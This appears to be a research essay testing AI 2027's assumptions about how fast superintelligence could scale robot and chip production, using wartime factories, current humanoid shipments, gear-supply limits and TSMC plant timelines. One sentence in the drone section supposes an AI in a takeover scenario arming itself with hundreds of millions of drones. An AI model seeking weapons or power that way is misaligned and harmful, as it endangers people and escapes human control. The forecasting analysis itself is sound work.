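Design changes took up much of the rest. Ford's methods needed a fixed design, because every alteration meant reworking expensive tools. The Army issued eight changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, and more followed after the plant opened. Workers were also hard to find, because the site was 35 miles from Detroit and at first had no highway or tram connection, though the plant eventually employed 42,000 people. Critics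 called it "Will it Run", and in September 1943, nearly two and a half years after groundbreaking, air force officials seriously suggested that the government take over its management.

The plant had made only 1,315 complete aircraft by the end of that year, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*, but it made more than four times as many in 1944 and 1945. The early investment in tools eventually saved labour. Consolidated had set up a temporary frame for each centre wing section, which took 250 hours of labour, and Ford's permanent frame cut this to one hour.

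Superintelligent managers could probably have avoided many of these delays, for instance by settling the design before cutting the dies. But they might also recreate Ford's problem, because AI 2027 expects each generation of robots to be more sophisticated than the last, and every improvement would interrupt the lines making the previous one. Freezing the design would allow faster production of a worse machine. The official history discusses this trade-off in relation to union leader Walter Reuther's plan to build 500 fighters a day in underused car plants, and concludes that freezing the 1940 models for production on that scale might have been disastrous.

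Willow Run also shows that output can briefly grow at the speed AI 2027 requires. The plant built 37 bombers in January 1943 and 146 in April, so its monthly output doubled about every six weeks. Over the following year it doubled about every seven months. A new plant's output grows quickly when its line first starts to work properly, and many plants opening together could produce the same jump across an industry. But AI 2027 requires almost six doublings in a row, and Willow Run's output doubled only twice at that pace, after 21 months of preparation.

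### What the Liberty shipyards learned

Liberty ships were standard cargo vessels that American yards built from 1941. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years. In 1943 they delivered an average of 3.4 a day, according to Naval Gazing (2021), a blog on naval history. Each ship still took about 85 days to build, so the yards must have had roughly 290 under construction at any one time.

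The labour needed for each ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944. Economists often use this as an example of learning by doing, and it gives a rough idea of what an AI system could gain by knowing everything at the start. If the first crews had worked as efficiently as those of 1944, the same number of workers could have built 2.2 times as many ships, a useful gain but well below the claimed factor of five.

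Even this figure probably overstates the value of knowledge. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed when he included new data on the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the gain came from sacrificing quality. In an earlier version of the paper, he had linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment per worker and to a higher risk of serious fractures that endangered the crews. An AI system could not have obtained the extra equipment just by knowing how to use it. It might have found methods the shipbuilders never discovered, and the wartime record puts no limit on how much those could have helped.

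### Is five times the wartime speed enough, or too much?

To compare the 60-fold rise in humanoid output that AI 2027 needs in 2028 with the war, divide the continuous growth rate it implies by the wartime rate:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\ln 60}{t\,\ln m}$$

Here $t$ is the time available in years and $m$ is the wartime yearly multiplier. The multiplier for airframe weight comes from the 41-fold rise over four years.

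| Wartime comparison | Yearly multiplier | Time to grow 60-fold | Speed-up needed for one year | Speed-up needed for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks | 4.47 | 2.7 years | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| US fighters | 2.8 | 4.0 years | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| US airframe weight | 2.5 | 4.4 years | 4.4 | 8.8 |

If the build-up lasts all of 2028, the guessed fivefold speedup is more than enough. If it starts only in mid-2028, as the order of events in the race ending suggests, even the comparison with tanks requires a speedup of slightly more than five times. The scenario is therefore roughly consistent with its assumption if the zones start early in the year.

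This doesn't tell us whether a fivefold speed-up is possible, and the wartime rates are an imperfect basis for comparison. They are hard to beat because manufacturers could fill idle shifts and use plants begun before the war. But they also understate what the factories could have produced by the end of the war, because the United States had more munitions plants than it needed by late 1943 and the government cut aircraft programmes in 1944. Humanoid robots are also much smaller than bombers, but nobody has mass-produced humanoid robots, whereas aircraft companies had years of experience building planes.

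Supporters of a large speed-up sometimes compare companies. SpaceX appears to have developed rockets several times faster than Blue Origin under the same laws of physics, so they argue that a superintelligent manager might beat today's best firms by a similar margin. But a firm's lead over a slow rival is weak evidence of how much time the leader still wastes. The wartime programme already had some of the best production managers of its day, including William Knudsen, who came from the car industry and helped to direct the programme, and Charles Sorensen of Ford, who planned Willow Run.

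Even so, the official history blames poor management, as well as shortages of materials and labour, for firms' failure to bring their plants into full production on time, which it says was the usual cause of late deliveries. In December 1942, four new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. This supports Forethought's view that AI systems directing human workers could raise output a great deal, and suggests that much of the 31 months an average assembly plant took was avoidable.

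### How much of a building schedule planning can remove

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai was among the fastest-built large plants of recent years. Binder gives its construction time as 168 days, and Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. The two figures would nearly match if the 168 days were working days, but 168 calendar days is only five and a half months. Chinese builders more often need 10 to 12 months, and comparable Western plants take two years or more.

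Concrete sets at the same speed in Shanghai as in Ohio, so most of the difference of 16 months or more between the two must come from permits, staffing, the order of construction steps, and distance from suppliers. A superintelligent planner could try to reduce all of these delays, for example by ordering machinery before construction began and training workers during it. It could not issue its own permits, but AI 2027 assumes that governments waive them.

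The remaining months are harder to remove. Denain and Rivière consider the production line a bigger job than the building, because engineers have to install precision equipment, check that it works to specification and develop the process. The equipment must first be machined and shipped. Ford already had a 3-million-square-foot building in Louisville, Kentucky, but Denain and Rivière put its conversion from petrol to electric vehicles at 8 to 10 months, as long as Tesla needed in Shanghai starting from bare ground. The wartime engine plants followed the same pattern.

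How much a planner could save depends on how much of the schedule is fixed in this way. Suppose curing, machining, shipping and testing take a fixed time $F$, and AI management makes everything else ten times faster. A project that now takes $T$ months would then take

$$F + \frac{T - F}{10}$$

Nobody has measured $F$, so the table uses values of two and four months. The table gives the time to the first usable product, which was 18 months for an average wartime assembly plant.

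| Project | Time now | If 2 months are fixed | If 4 months are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Western plant | 24 months | 4.2 months (5.7 times faster) | 6.0 months (4.0 times) |
| Wartime assembly plant | 18 months | 3.6 months (5.0 times) | 5.4 months (3.3 times) |
| Louisville conversion | 9 months | 2.7 months (3.3 times) | 4.5 months (2.0 times) |
| Tesla Shanghai | 8 months | 2.6 months (3.1 times) | 4.4 months (1.8 times) |

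A fivefold speed-up over slow projects looks possible, but it looks unlikely for the best modern ones because people have already removed much of the waste. For Shanghai, it would mean starting trial production within seven weeks of breaking ground. AI systems might also shorten the fixed steps by designing robots that ordinary machine tools can make, or by flying in parts that now go by sea. These savings would depend on engineering rather than better scheduling.

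AI 2027 may not require any single conversion to go five times faster. Its slowdown ending allows four or five months, about half the time Louisville took, and the table suggests this is achievable even if four months of the work can't be shortened. But that is only the time to the first products. Willow Run took another 19 months to go from its first bomber to one an hour, and a superintelligent manager would have to shorten that stage by a much larger factor.

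Converting many plants at once is harder. Ford could order equipment for Louisville from suppliers that had spare capacity, but a buyer refitting a whole industry would have to wait while the equipment makers expanded. In 1941, shortages of tools and materials were holding up American munitions production, and by mid-1943 the country had a substantial surplus of machine tools. At five times the speed, those two years would become about five months, which is all the time the slowdown ending allows for the entire conversion.

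## Robot production: current output, factories and parts

How much a shortage of parts and machinery would slow a robot build-up depends on how far output has to rise. Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025 for five types of robot and calculated how quickly yearly output had been doubling since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
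| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid output can keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million in 2031, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that demand could run out long before it reached millions. Quadrupeds are a better guide because companies buy them for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, and their prices are more than 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics.

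The wheeled robots are mostly vacuum cleaners. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods, grew 24% in 2025 but reached only about 250,000 units, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

### What makers shipped in 2026

Counts of humanoids differ even for 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with Denain and Rivière. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments, while Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) reported that Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 robots produced. The highest count is less than double the lowest, so the disagreement hardly matters for forecasts in the millions.

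Global humanoid robot shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count, a rise from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, which is a doubling time of 6.3 months. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). That is 45% above Counterpoint's quarterly average for the first half and implies a doubling time of about eight months.

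Growth seems to be slowing roughly as Denain and Rivière assumed, though one quarter is limited evidence. Their projection of 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 assumes the doubling time will lengthen from six months to nine. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there would give about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Market researchers expect a sharper slowdown after that. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Omdia expects the total to pass a million in the early 2030s. Both forecasts are for an ordinary growing market, not one in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work.

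Few of the humanoid robots shipped so far work in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, while factories accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports a share of more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses, perhaps because its source counts robots hired out for shows as commercial. In the third quarter, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse robots as at the proof-of-concept stage.

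### Announced capacity and actual deliveries

In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. For humanoid robots, the difference can be very large.

| Maker and plant | Announced capacity or rate | Robots made or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year | no figure released |
| Agility, RoboFab | 10,000 a year | 150–500 a year |
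| Figure, BotQ | one an hour | over 350 in total |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10,000 a year | about 3,200 in the third quarter of 2026 (whole company) |

Figure, an American start-up, says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. If output grew 24-fold in that time, it doubled every 26 days, as fast as the fastest scenarios require. But the line has only demonstrated that hourly pace and has not kept it up for a year. Working around the clock at that pace, it would have made all 350 robots in about two weeks. Almost a fifth of the robots also fail their first end-of-line inspection.

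The Chinese firms have delivered far more. AgiBot, the largest maker, had produced 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTECH says in a post quoted in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) that it went from 1,000 to 10,000 units in less than nine months. The 10,000 figure is the capacity of its new plant in Liuzhou, and third-quarter shipments suggest that UBTECH is now selling at about that rate. Much of the increase, however, came from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions.

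Tesla's project at its Fremont factory in California is the closest thing yet to the car-plant conversions in AI 2027. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reported in October that the factory has started to make the Optimus humanoid where it used to make the Model S and Model X. The last of those cars left the line in early May. Tesla cleared the old equipment in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and announced the start of robot production about five and a half months after the last car. Ford needed 8 to 10 months at Louisville, and the slowdown ending of AI 2027 allows four or five, so human managers have already come close to the scenario's timetable for a single line. Tesla did have a head start, since it had announced the change in January and already had a robot to build.

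Reaching full output on the line is likely to take much longer. Elon Musk wants Tesla to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, five times what Denain and Rivière project for the whole world at that date. Musk has said that most of the machinery for this is already in place but that output will rise slowly at first.

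### Floor space and workers for ten million a year

To see what factories a much larger industry would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, which the American robot maker Agility built to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. They suspect the target is too high and count only 60% of it, which gives 0.09 robots per square foot a year, slightly below the 0.1 vehicles of a typical car factory. Ten million humanoids a year would then need

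$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{0.09} \approx 110 \text{ million square feet}$$

or about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas.

UBTECH's new plant offers a check on this figure. It covers 14,000 square metres (about 150,000 square feet), according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. At 10,000 robots a year, that is 0.07 robots per square foot, and at that density ten million robots would need 27 or 28 large plants instead of 20. But the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, so it needs only about 1,700 hours to make 10,000, roughly one shift a day. Running day and night, it could make five times as many if parts arrived fast enough, so floor space seems to be a weak limit on production.

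Labour isn't much of a limit either. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the 20 plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would require nearly 800,000 workers across the 20 plants, although large plants should need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is less than 20 times Willow Run's wartime workforce, and most of the jobs need little training.

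The first capable robots would add little to output by assembling other robots, because people could easily do that work. At Liuzhou, humanoids load and move materials, while final assembly relies on robotic arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables. Robots would speed up growth more by making scarce parts, or later, when human labour ran short.

### Why gears limit the number of humanoids

An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. A reducer is a compact gearbox between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has one at each major joint, 20 to 40 in all. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number needed for a fairly simple robot:

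| Type of reducer | Typical place | Number per robot | World output a year | Humanoids this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs and other load-bearing joints | 6 | 3 million | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | 4 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists and fingers | 12 | 12 million | 1 million |

The supply of the scarcest types of reducer limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. The practical limit is lower, because that figure is only possible if nobody else buys any reducers. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

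The cap also depends on the design of the robots' hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the extra reducers were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 strain wave gears instead of 12, and present supply would cover only about 214,000 robots. Simple grippers would avoid this increase, and robots with good software can already do some precise work with grippers.

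CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that such ceilings are meaningful. It considers demand for robot parts nearly impossible to estimate because makers have no standard parts list and supply data are poor. But Figure's production suggests that Denain and Rivière's list is at least reasonable. The company had made over 9,000 actuators by the time it had delivered 350 robots, or about 26 per robot if few were spares.

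Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese firms are also investing heavily and accepting low profits, and suppliers and robot makers are located close together. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

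Robot makers would then run into shortages of other parts. By the same method, current supply could equip this many humanoids a year:

| Part | Humanoids a year | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure joint angles) | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.7-fold |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
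| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

Denain and Rivière think these figures understate real supply. Still, a robot boom would require several specialised industries to expand at once, and the slowest to grow would limit robot output. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many critical parts as at an early stage for large-scale production.

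### Output three years after a surge in demand

For their scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière estimate these annual rates of production at the end of 2030:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | At or beyond the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
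| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoid production could pass 15 million only if scale-up went unusually well, particularly for reducers, and probably only if the robots had simple hands. Wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million, but the estimates based on factories and parts are lower because new capacity takes time to open.

Drone production can grow faster in the first year because workshops can make drones without special factories. In a takeover scenario, an AI system that needed weapons could therefore have hundreds of millions of drones while it still depended on people to run power stations and repair machines.

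The estimates assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run everything. They also leave out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. The estimates therefore work better as a forecast for a world with excellent robots but no superintelligence than as a limit on what AI could do.

### A billion robots from the world's car plants

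Todd reaches a figure about a hundred times larger in *How quickly could robots scale up*. He starts from the weight of material that car factories process. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each, and he assumes that a robot weighs 80 kilograms. He then halves the result to allow for losses in conversion:

$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500}{80} \times 0.5 \approx 840 \text{ million robots a year}$$

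Todd rounds this to a billion and, citing the wartime conversions, suggests that car makers might reach that number in under five years. He expects customers to want that many. If costs fell 20% with every doubling of output, a thousandfold rise in production would cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. At that price, a robot working day and night for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour, before maintenance and electricity.

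The weak step in Todd's estimate is treating a kilogram of robot like a kilogram of car. Actuators account for 62% of the cost of a humanoid, according to a Siemens breakdown in Humanoid.guide's *The floor was modest. The keynotes were not* (2026). Making a billion robots a year with six planetary reducers each (gearboxes used in actuators) would require six billion reducers a year, and the world makes three million. Output would have to rise 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings. If the 10- to 30-fold rise that Denain and Rivière think plausible happened entirely in the three years after demand surged, reducer output would double every 7 to 11 months. At that pace, it would take roughly seven to ten years to reach the output needed for a billion robots a year. Accounting for reducers therefore adds at least two years to Todd's estimate, and perhaps five.

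Todd says that some other input might be the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing to correct him. One reader replied that the flow of materials and parts limits production far more often than the factory does, and guessed that robots would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. Musk's experience supports the first part of that reply. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, he said that Tesla could buy wheels, windows and mirrors for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but no supply chain existed for Optimus, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

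Car makers and their suppliers already cut gears in huge numbers, and some of their machines might be able to make reducers, which would ease the gear shortage. Engineers might also design joints that need fewer precision gears. Nobody seems to have estimated how much either would help, so Todd's five-year timeline is possible but depends on converting the parts industry as well as the car plants, and neither conversion has been tested.

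Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence differs from Todd's five-year estimate mainly in assuming that superintelligence, rather than people, manages the factories. Kokotajlo thought that people who treated robots as the key to winning a war could reach that rate in about five years, and he expected superintelligence to be several times faster. Todd's five years exclude help from superintelligence, but he guesses that it could speed things up by a factor of 2 to 10, which would cut his estimate to between six months and two and a half years.

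| Estimate | Robots a year | Time allowed | Managers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, plausible case | 5–10 million | 3 years after a surge in demand | people | factories and parts |
| Todd | about 1 billion | under 5 years after robots can do the work | people | weight of material |
| Kokotajlo | 1 billion | about 1 year after superintelligence | AI | wartime growth, sped up |
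| AI 2027 | 12 million | about 1 year after superintelligence | AI | converted car plants |

To meet Kokotajlo's date with present robot designs, reducer makers would have to multiply their output 2,000-fold in 12 months. Even in China a new factory takes at least six months, so there is time for only one or two rounds of building. If AI managers could open a factory in two months, there would be time for six rounds, but each would have to multiply capacity by about 3.5, and the makers of gear-cutting machines would have to keep up. Meeting the date seems to require a different kind of robot joint, not just better management, though a superintelligent engineer might well invent one.

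AI 2027's figure is much lower, at 12 million robots a year in late 2028. Its superintelligence arrives at about the same time as Denain and Rivière's surge in demand, so the dates can be compared directly. If output doubled every year after 2030, the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible would reach 12 million between early 2031 and early 2032, a little over two to three years later than in AI 2027. Starting from the output they consider clearly achievable, it would take until the end of 2032 or 2033, four or five years later than in AI 2027.

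In the plausible case, people would need 39 to 51 months to do what AI does in 12 in AI 2027, so AI would have to work three to four times as fast, which is within the fivefold speed-up guessed in the scenario. But reducer output would have to rise 24-fold in the same year, mostly at Chinese firms that already build quickly. For plants like Tesla's in Shanghai, fixed steps such as machining and testing might limit the speed-up to two or three times. That is slightly too slow for 12 million humanoids by the end of 2028, but fast enough for the mixture of humanoids, driverless vehicles and simpler machines described in the slowdown ending.

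### Reliability

Factories can build robots faster than they can make them reliable. At a conference in Stuttgart in September 2026, André Scholz of Siemens compared humanoid prototypes with the needs of Siemens's own plants, Humanoid.guide reported. The prototypes run for two to four hours, while a shift lasts 8 to 12 hours and a plant may work three shifts a day. Siemens wants robots to be available 95% of the time, which leaves 72 minutes a day for charging, cooling and repairs if they work around the clock. It also wants the price to fall from €250,000 to €30,000.

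Short running times would hinder a fast scenario but not rule it out. If a robot could work only three hours of every eight, a factory would need 2.7 robots for each post, and the industry would need about one and a half more doublings to do the same work.

Mistakes are harder to make up for by adding robots. In a trial by the appliance maker Arçelik-LG, a humanoid picked up and placed rubber parts in 12-second cycles and succeeded 85% of the time. At that rate, it would make 300 attempts an hour and fail 45 times, and each failure might stop the line until someone cleared it. More robots would produce proportionally more failures. Better software could presumably prevent most of them, and an AI as capable as the one in AI 2027 might develop it quickly.

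The motors would be harder for AI to fix. Arçelik-LG and the car maker Renault both reported that they overheat after two to three hours. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than hardware does. That may be true of their skill, but fixing an overheating motor requires better cooling, a lighter load or a new design, followed by a long endurance test.

Lee's worry about robots that wear out quickly also applies to AI 2027's figure of 12 million robots a year. If each robot lasted three years, as Todd assumes, the workforce would eventually reach 36 million. If each lasted three months, the workforce would never pass 3 million, and factories would use most of their reducers to replace broken robots.

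Tesla is starting mass production before it has solved these problems. Musk expects work on the robot's reliability and service life to continue until the end of 2027, when Tesla plans its first deliveries to other companies. Until then, 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots will practise tasks at Tesla's "Optimus Academy" to produce training data for the next version of their software.

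## Chip production: what the scenarios assume and how fast plants are built

Robots and the AI systems that direct them run on chips, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. In AI 2027, slow plant construction doesn't delay superintelligence, because better software produces it on chips the industry was already going to make. Chip plants matter more afterwards, when an AI-run economy needs computing power for millions of new robots.

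### Computing power up to the end of 2027

The scenario's figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's five authors. Dean measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. He expects the world's total to rise from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Of that annual growth, a factor of 1.65 comes from more chips and 1.35 from better chips.

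| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made (millions, counted by area as H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Average performance for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Yearly output (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total in existence at year end (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Dean counts chips by area because new ones are larger. He expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but about 2.4 times as big, so only 2.5 times as fast per square millimetre. He thinks automated chip design would raise average performance in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, because AI companies would use most of their automated researchers for other things.

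The leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's, because its share of the total also rises. OpenAI's recent growth roughly matches this. Its data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and its own forecast implies about 2.5-fold growth a year to the end of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so on Dean's efficiency figures, OpenAI's forecast amounts to about 2.9-fold growth a year in computing power.

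In AI 2027, the leap to superintelligence depends on software. During 2027 the leading company's computing power only roughly doubles, from 7 million to 15 million H100-equivalents. Meanwhile, its AI research speeds up from four times the unaided human pace to 2,000 times, and its models shrink to a fifth of their size while becoming far more capable. The scenario therefore needs no chip plants beyond those already under construction to reach superintelligence.

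The scenario's later need for chip plants is less clear, because Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention them when they describe the special economic zones of 2028 or the doubling time of the robot economy. But if the number of robots doubles every year, the computing power that runs them has to double too, unless each robot needs less of it over time.

### From silicon wafer to finished AI chip

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip plant prints, etches and coats the wafer many times, then cuts it into chips. Dean estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of leading AI chips. TSMC names its processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes.

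An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix makes about 60% of it, and Samsung and Micron make most of the rest. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

The scarcest of these inputs limits the number of finished chips. Dean expected wafers to be plentiful until the end of 2027, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023. Until then, he expected packaging and memory to be the limits. Makers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024, and he assumed that capacity would double every year after that. He then divided by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which gives his growth factor of about 1.65. After 2027, he expected wafers to run short and growth in the number of chips to slow to about 1.25-fold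 a year.

He was right about packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that the company's packaging capacity is "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let his customers buy more of TSMC's wafers.

Memory seems to be at least as scarce. Wei joked on the same call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. A margin that high suggests buyers are bidding against one another for too few chips. Wei also said that rising component prices were hurting the consumer device market.

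But wafers have run short sooner than Dean expected. TSMC is adding three 3nm plants, and Wei said the gap between supply and demand was "so big" that the company was trying to open new plants as fast as possible. Supply will probably stay tight for another three years, according to *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026).

EUV machines don't seem to be holding TSMC back now. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck in its expansion. A sudden surge in orders could create one, because the number of EUV machines can't grow faster than ASML builds them, whatever chip makers are willing to pay. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. If so, the expansion takes at least a year and a half to deliver extra machines, which chip makers then have to install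 and get working.

### How long a chip plant takes

Analysts have asked Wei several times whether a newcomer with enough money could catch up. His consistent answer, quoted by the industry website SemiWiki, is that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A plant that uses a new process takes longer, because engineers have to develop the process first.

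| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| TSMC plant in Taiwan, groundbreaking to production | about 2 years |
| TSMC's first plant in Arizona, groundbreaking to production | about 5 years |
| Any new plant, start of building to full output | 3–5 years |
| New process, development to high-volume production | 5–7 years |

TSMC's first Arizona plant took three years longer to build than its plants in Taiwan, which shows how much delay bad conditions can cause. Labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers held it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TSMC now knows which contractors it can rely on and hopes to build later American plants almost as fast as Taiwanese ones. Superintelligent managers might have avoided the extra three years. They would find it harder to improve on the two years a plant takes in Taiwan, where TSMC has built many plants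 and has strong reasons to build quickly.

Some stages of building a chip plant take longer than putting up the building. By April 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona plant and planned to start production there in the second half of 2027, according to the news agency site Focus Taiwan. In October, 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had brought the date forward to the third quarter of 2027. That still leaves at least 14 months for installing and testing equipment.

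Chip plants can take longer to build than their announcements suggest. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3nm plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than Wei's minimum for building a plant, but TSMC may have prepared the site or ordered the machines beforehand.

Spending has risen much faster than capacity can. TSMC invested $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. But the research firm TrendForce reports Wei as saying that the 2026 spending will add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. Even if investors offered TSMC unlimited money in late 2026, the supply of chips at the end of 2027 would be almost the same.

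Output can rise very quickly once a plant is ready. TSMC's newest process, 2nm, provided 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Since total revenue also grew, 2nm revenue roughly tripled in three months. Like Willow Run's best months, this growth followed years of preparation, and its pace is unlikely to last several quarters.

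If superintelligent managers could build chip plants five times faster, as AI 2027 guesses for factory conversions, Wei's three to five years would become 7 to 12 months. Plants begun in January 2028 would reach full output between August and the end of the year. The last stage, ramping up to full output, is the hardest to speed up. If a wafer takes three months to go through the whole process, engineers who change a setting in an early step must wait that long to see the full effect on finished chips. An ordinary ramp-up of one to two years allows four to eight such rounds, but a ramp-up five times as fast would allow only one. AI systems could learn more from each round and test half-finished wafers, but they would have to get nearly everything right at the first attempt.

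### Diverting capacity to AI and adding new capacity

AI chip production can grow in two ways, which are easy to confuse in the sales figures. Chip makers can give AI a larger share of the wafers they already make, or they can make more wafers:

$$\text{wafers for AI} = \text{total wafers} \times \text{AI's share}$$

Most of the recent growth in AI chip production has come from shifting leading-edge capacity to AI chips from other products. By Dean's figures, the area of AI chips made each year grows 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2026. He puts the growth of leading-edge capacity at about 15% a year, or 1.5-fold over three years. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from AI's larger share of that capacity. TSMC is also moving capacity between processes, for example by converting 5nm machines to make 3nm chips.

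Diverting leading-edge wafers from other products can increase AI's supply only until AI uses all of them. If AI uses a fifth of these wafers, diversion can raise its supply fivefold at most, or 2.3 doublings. After that, output can't grow until new plants are built.

| AI's share of wafers | Largest possible rise from diversion | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Dean's maximum for 2023) | 33-fold | 5.1 |
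| 20% (round number) | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 40% (Dean's maximum for 2027) | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| 68% (high-performance computing, third quarter of 2026) | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |

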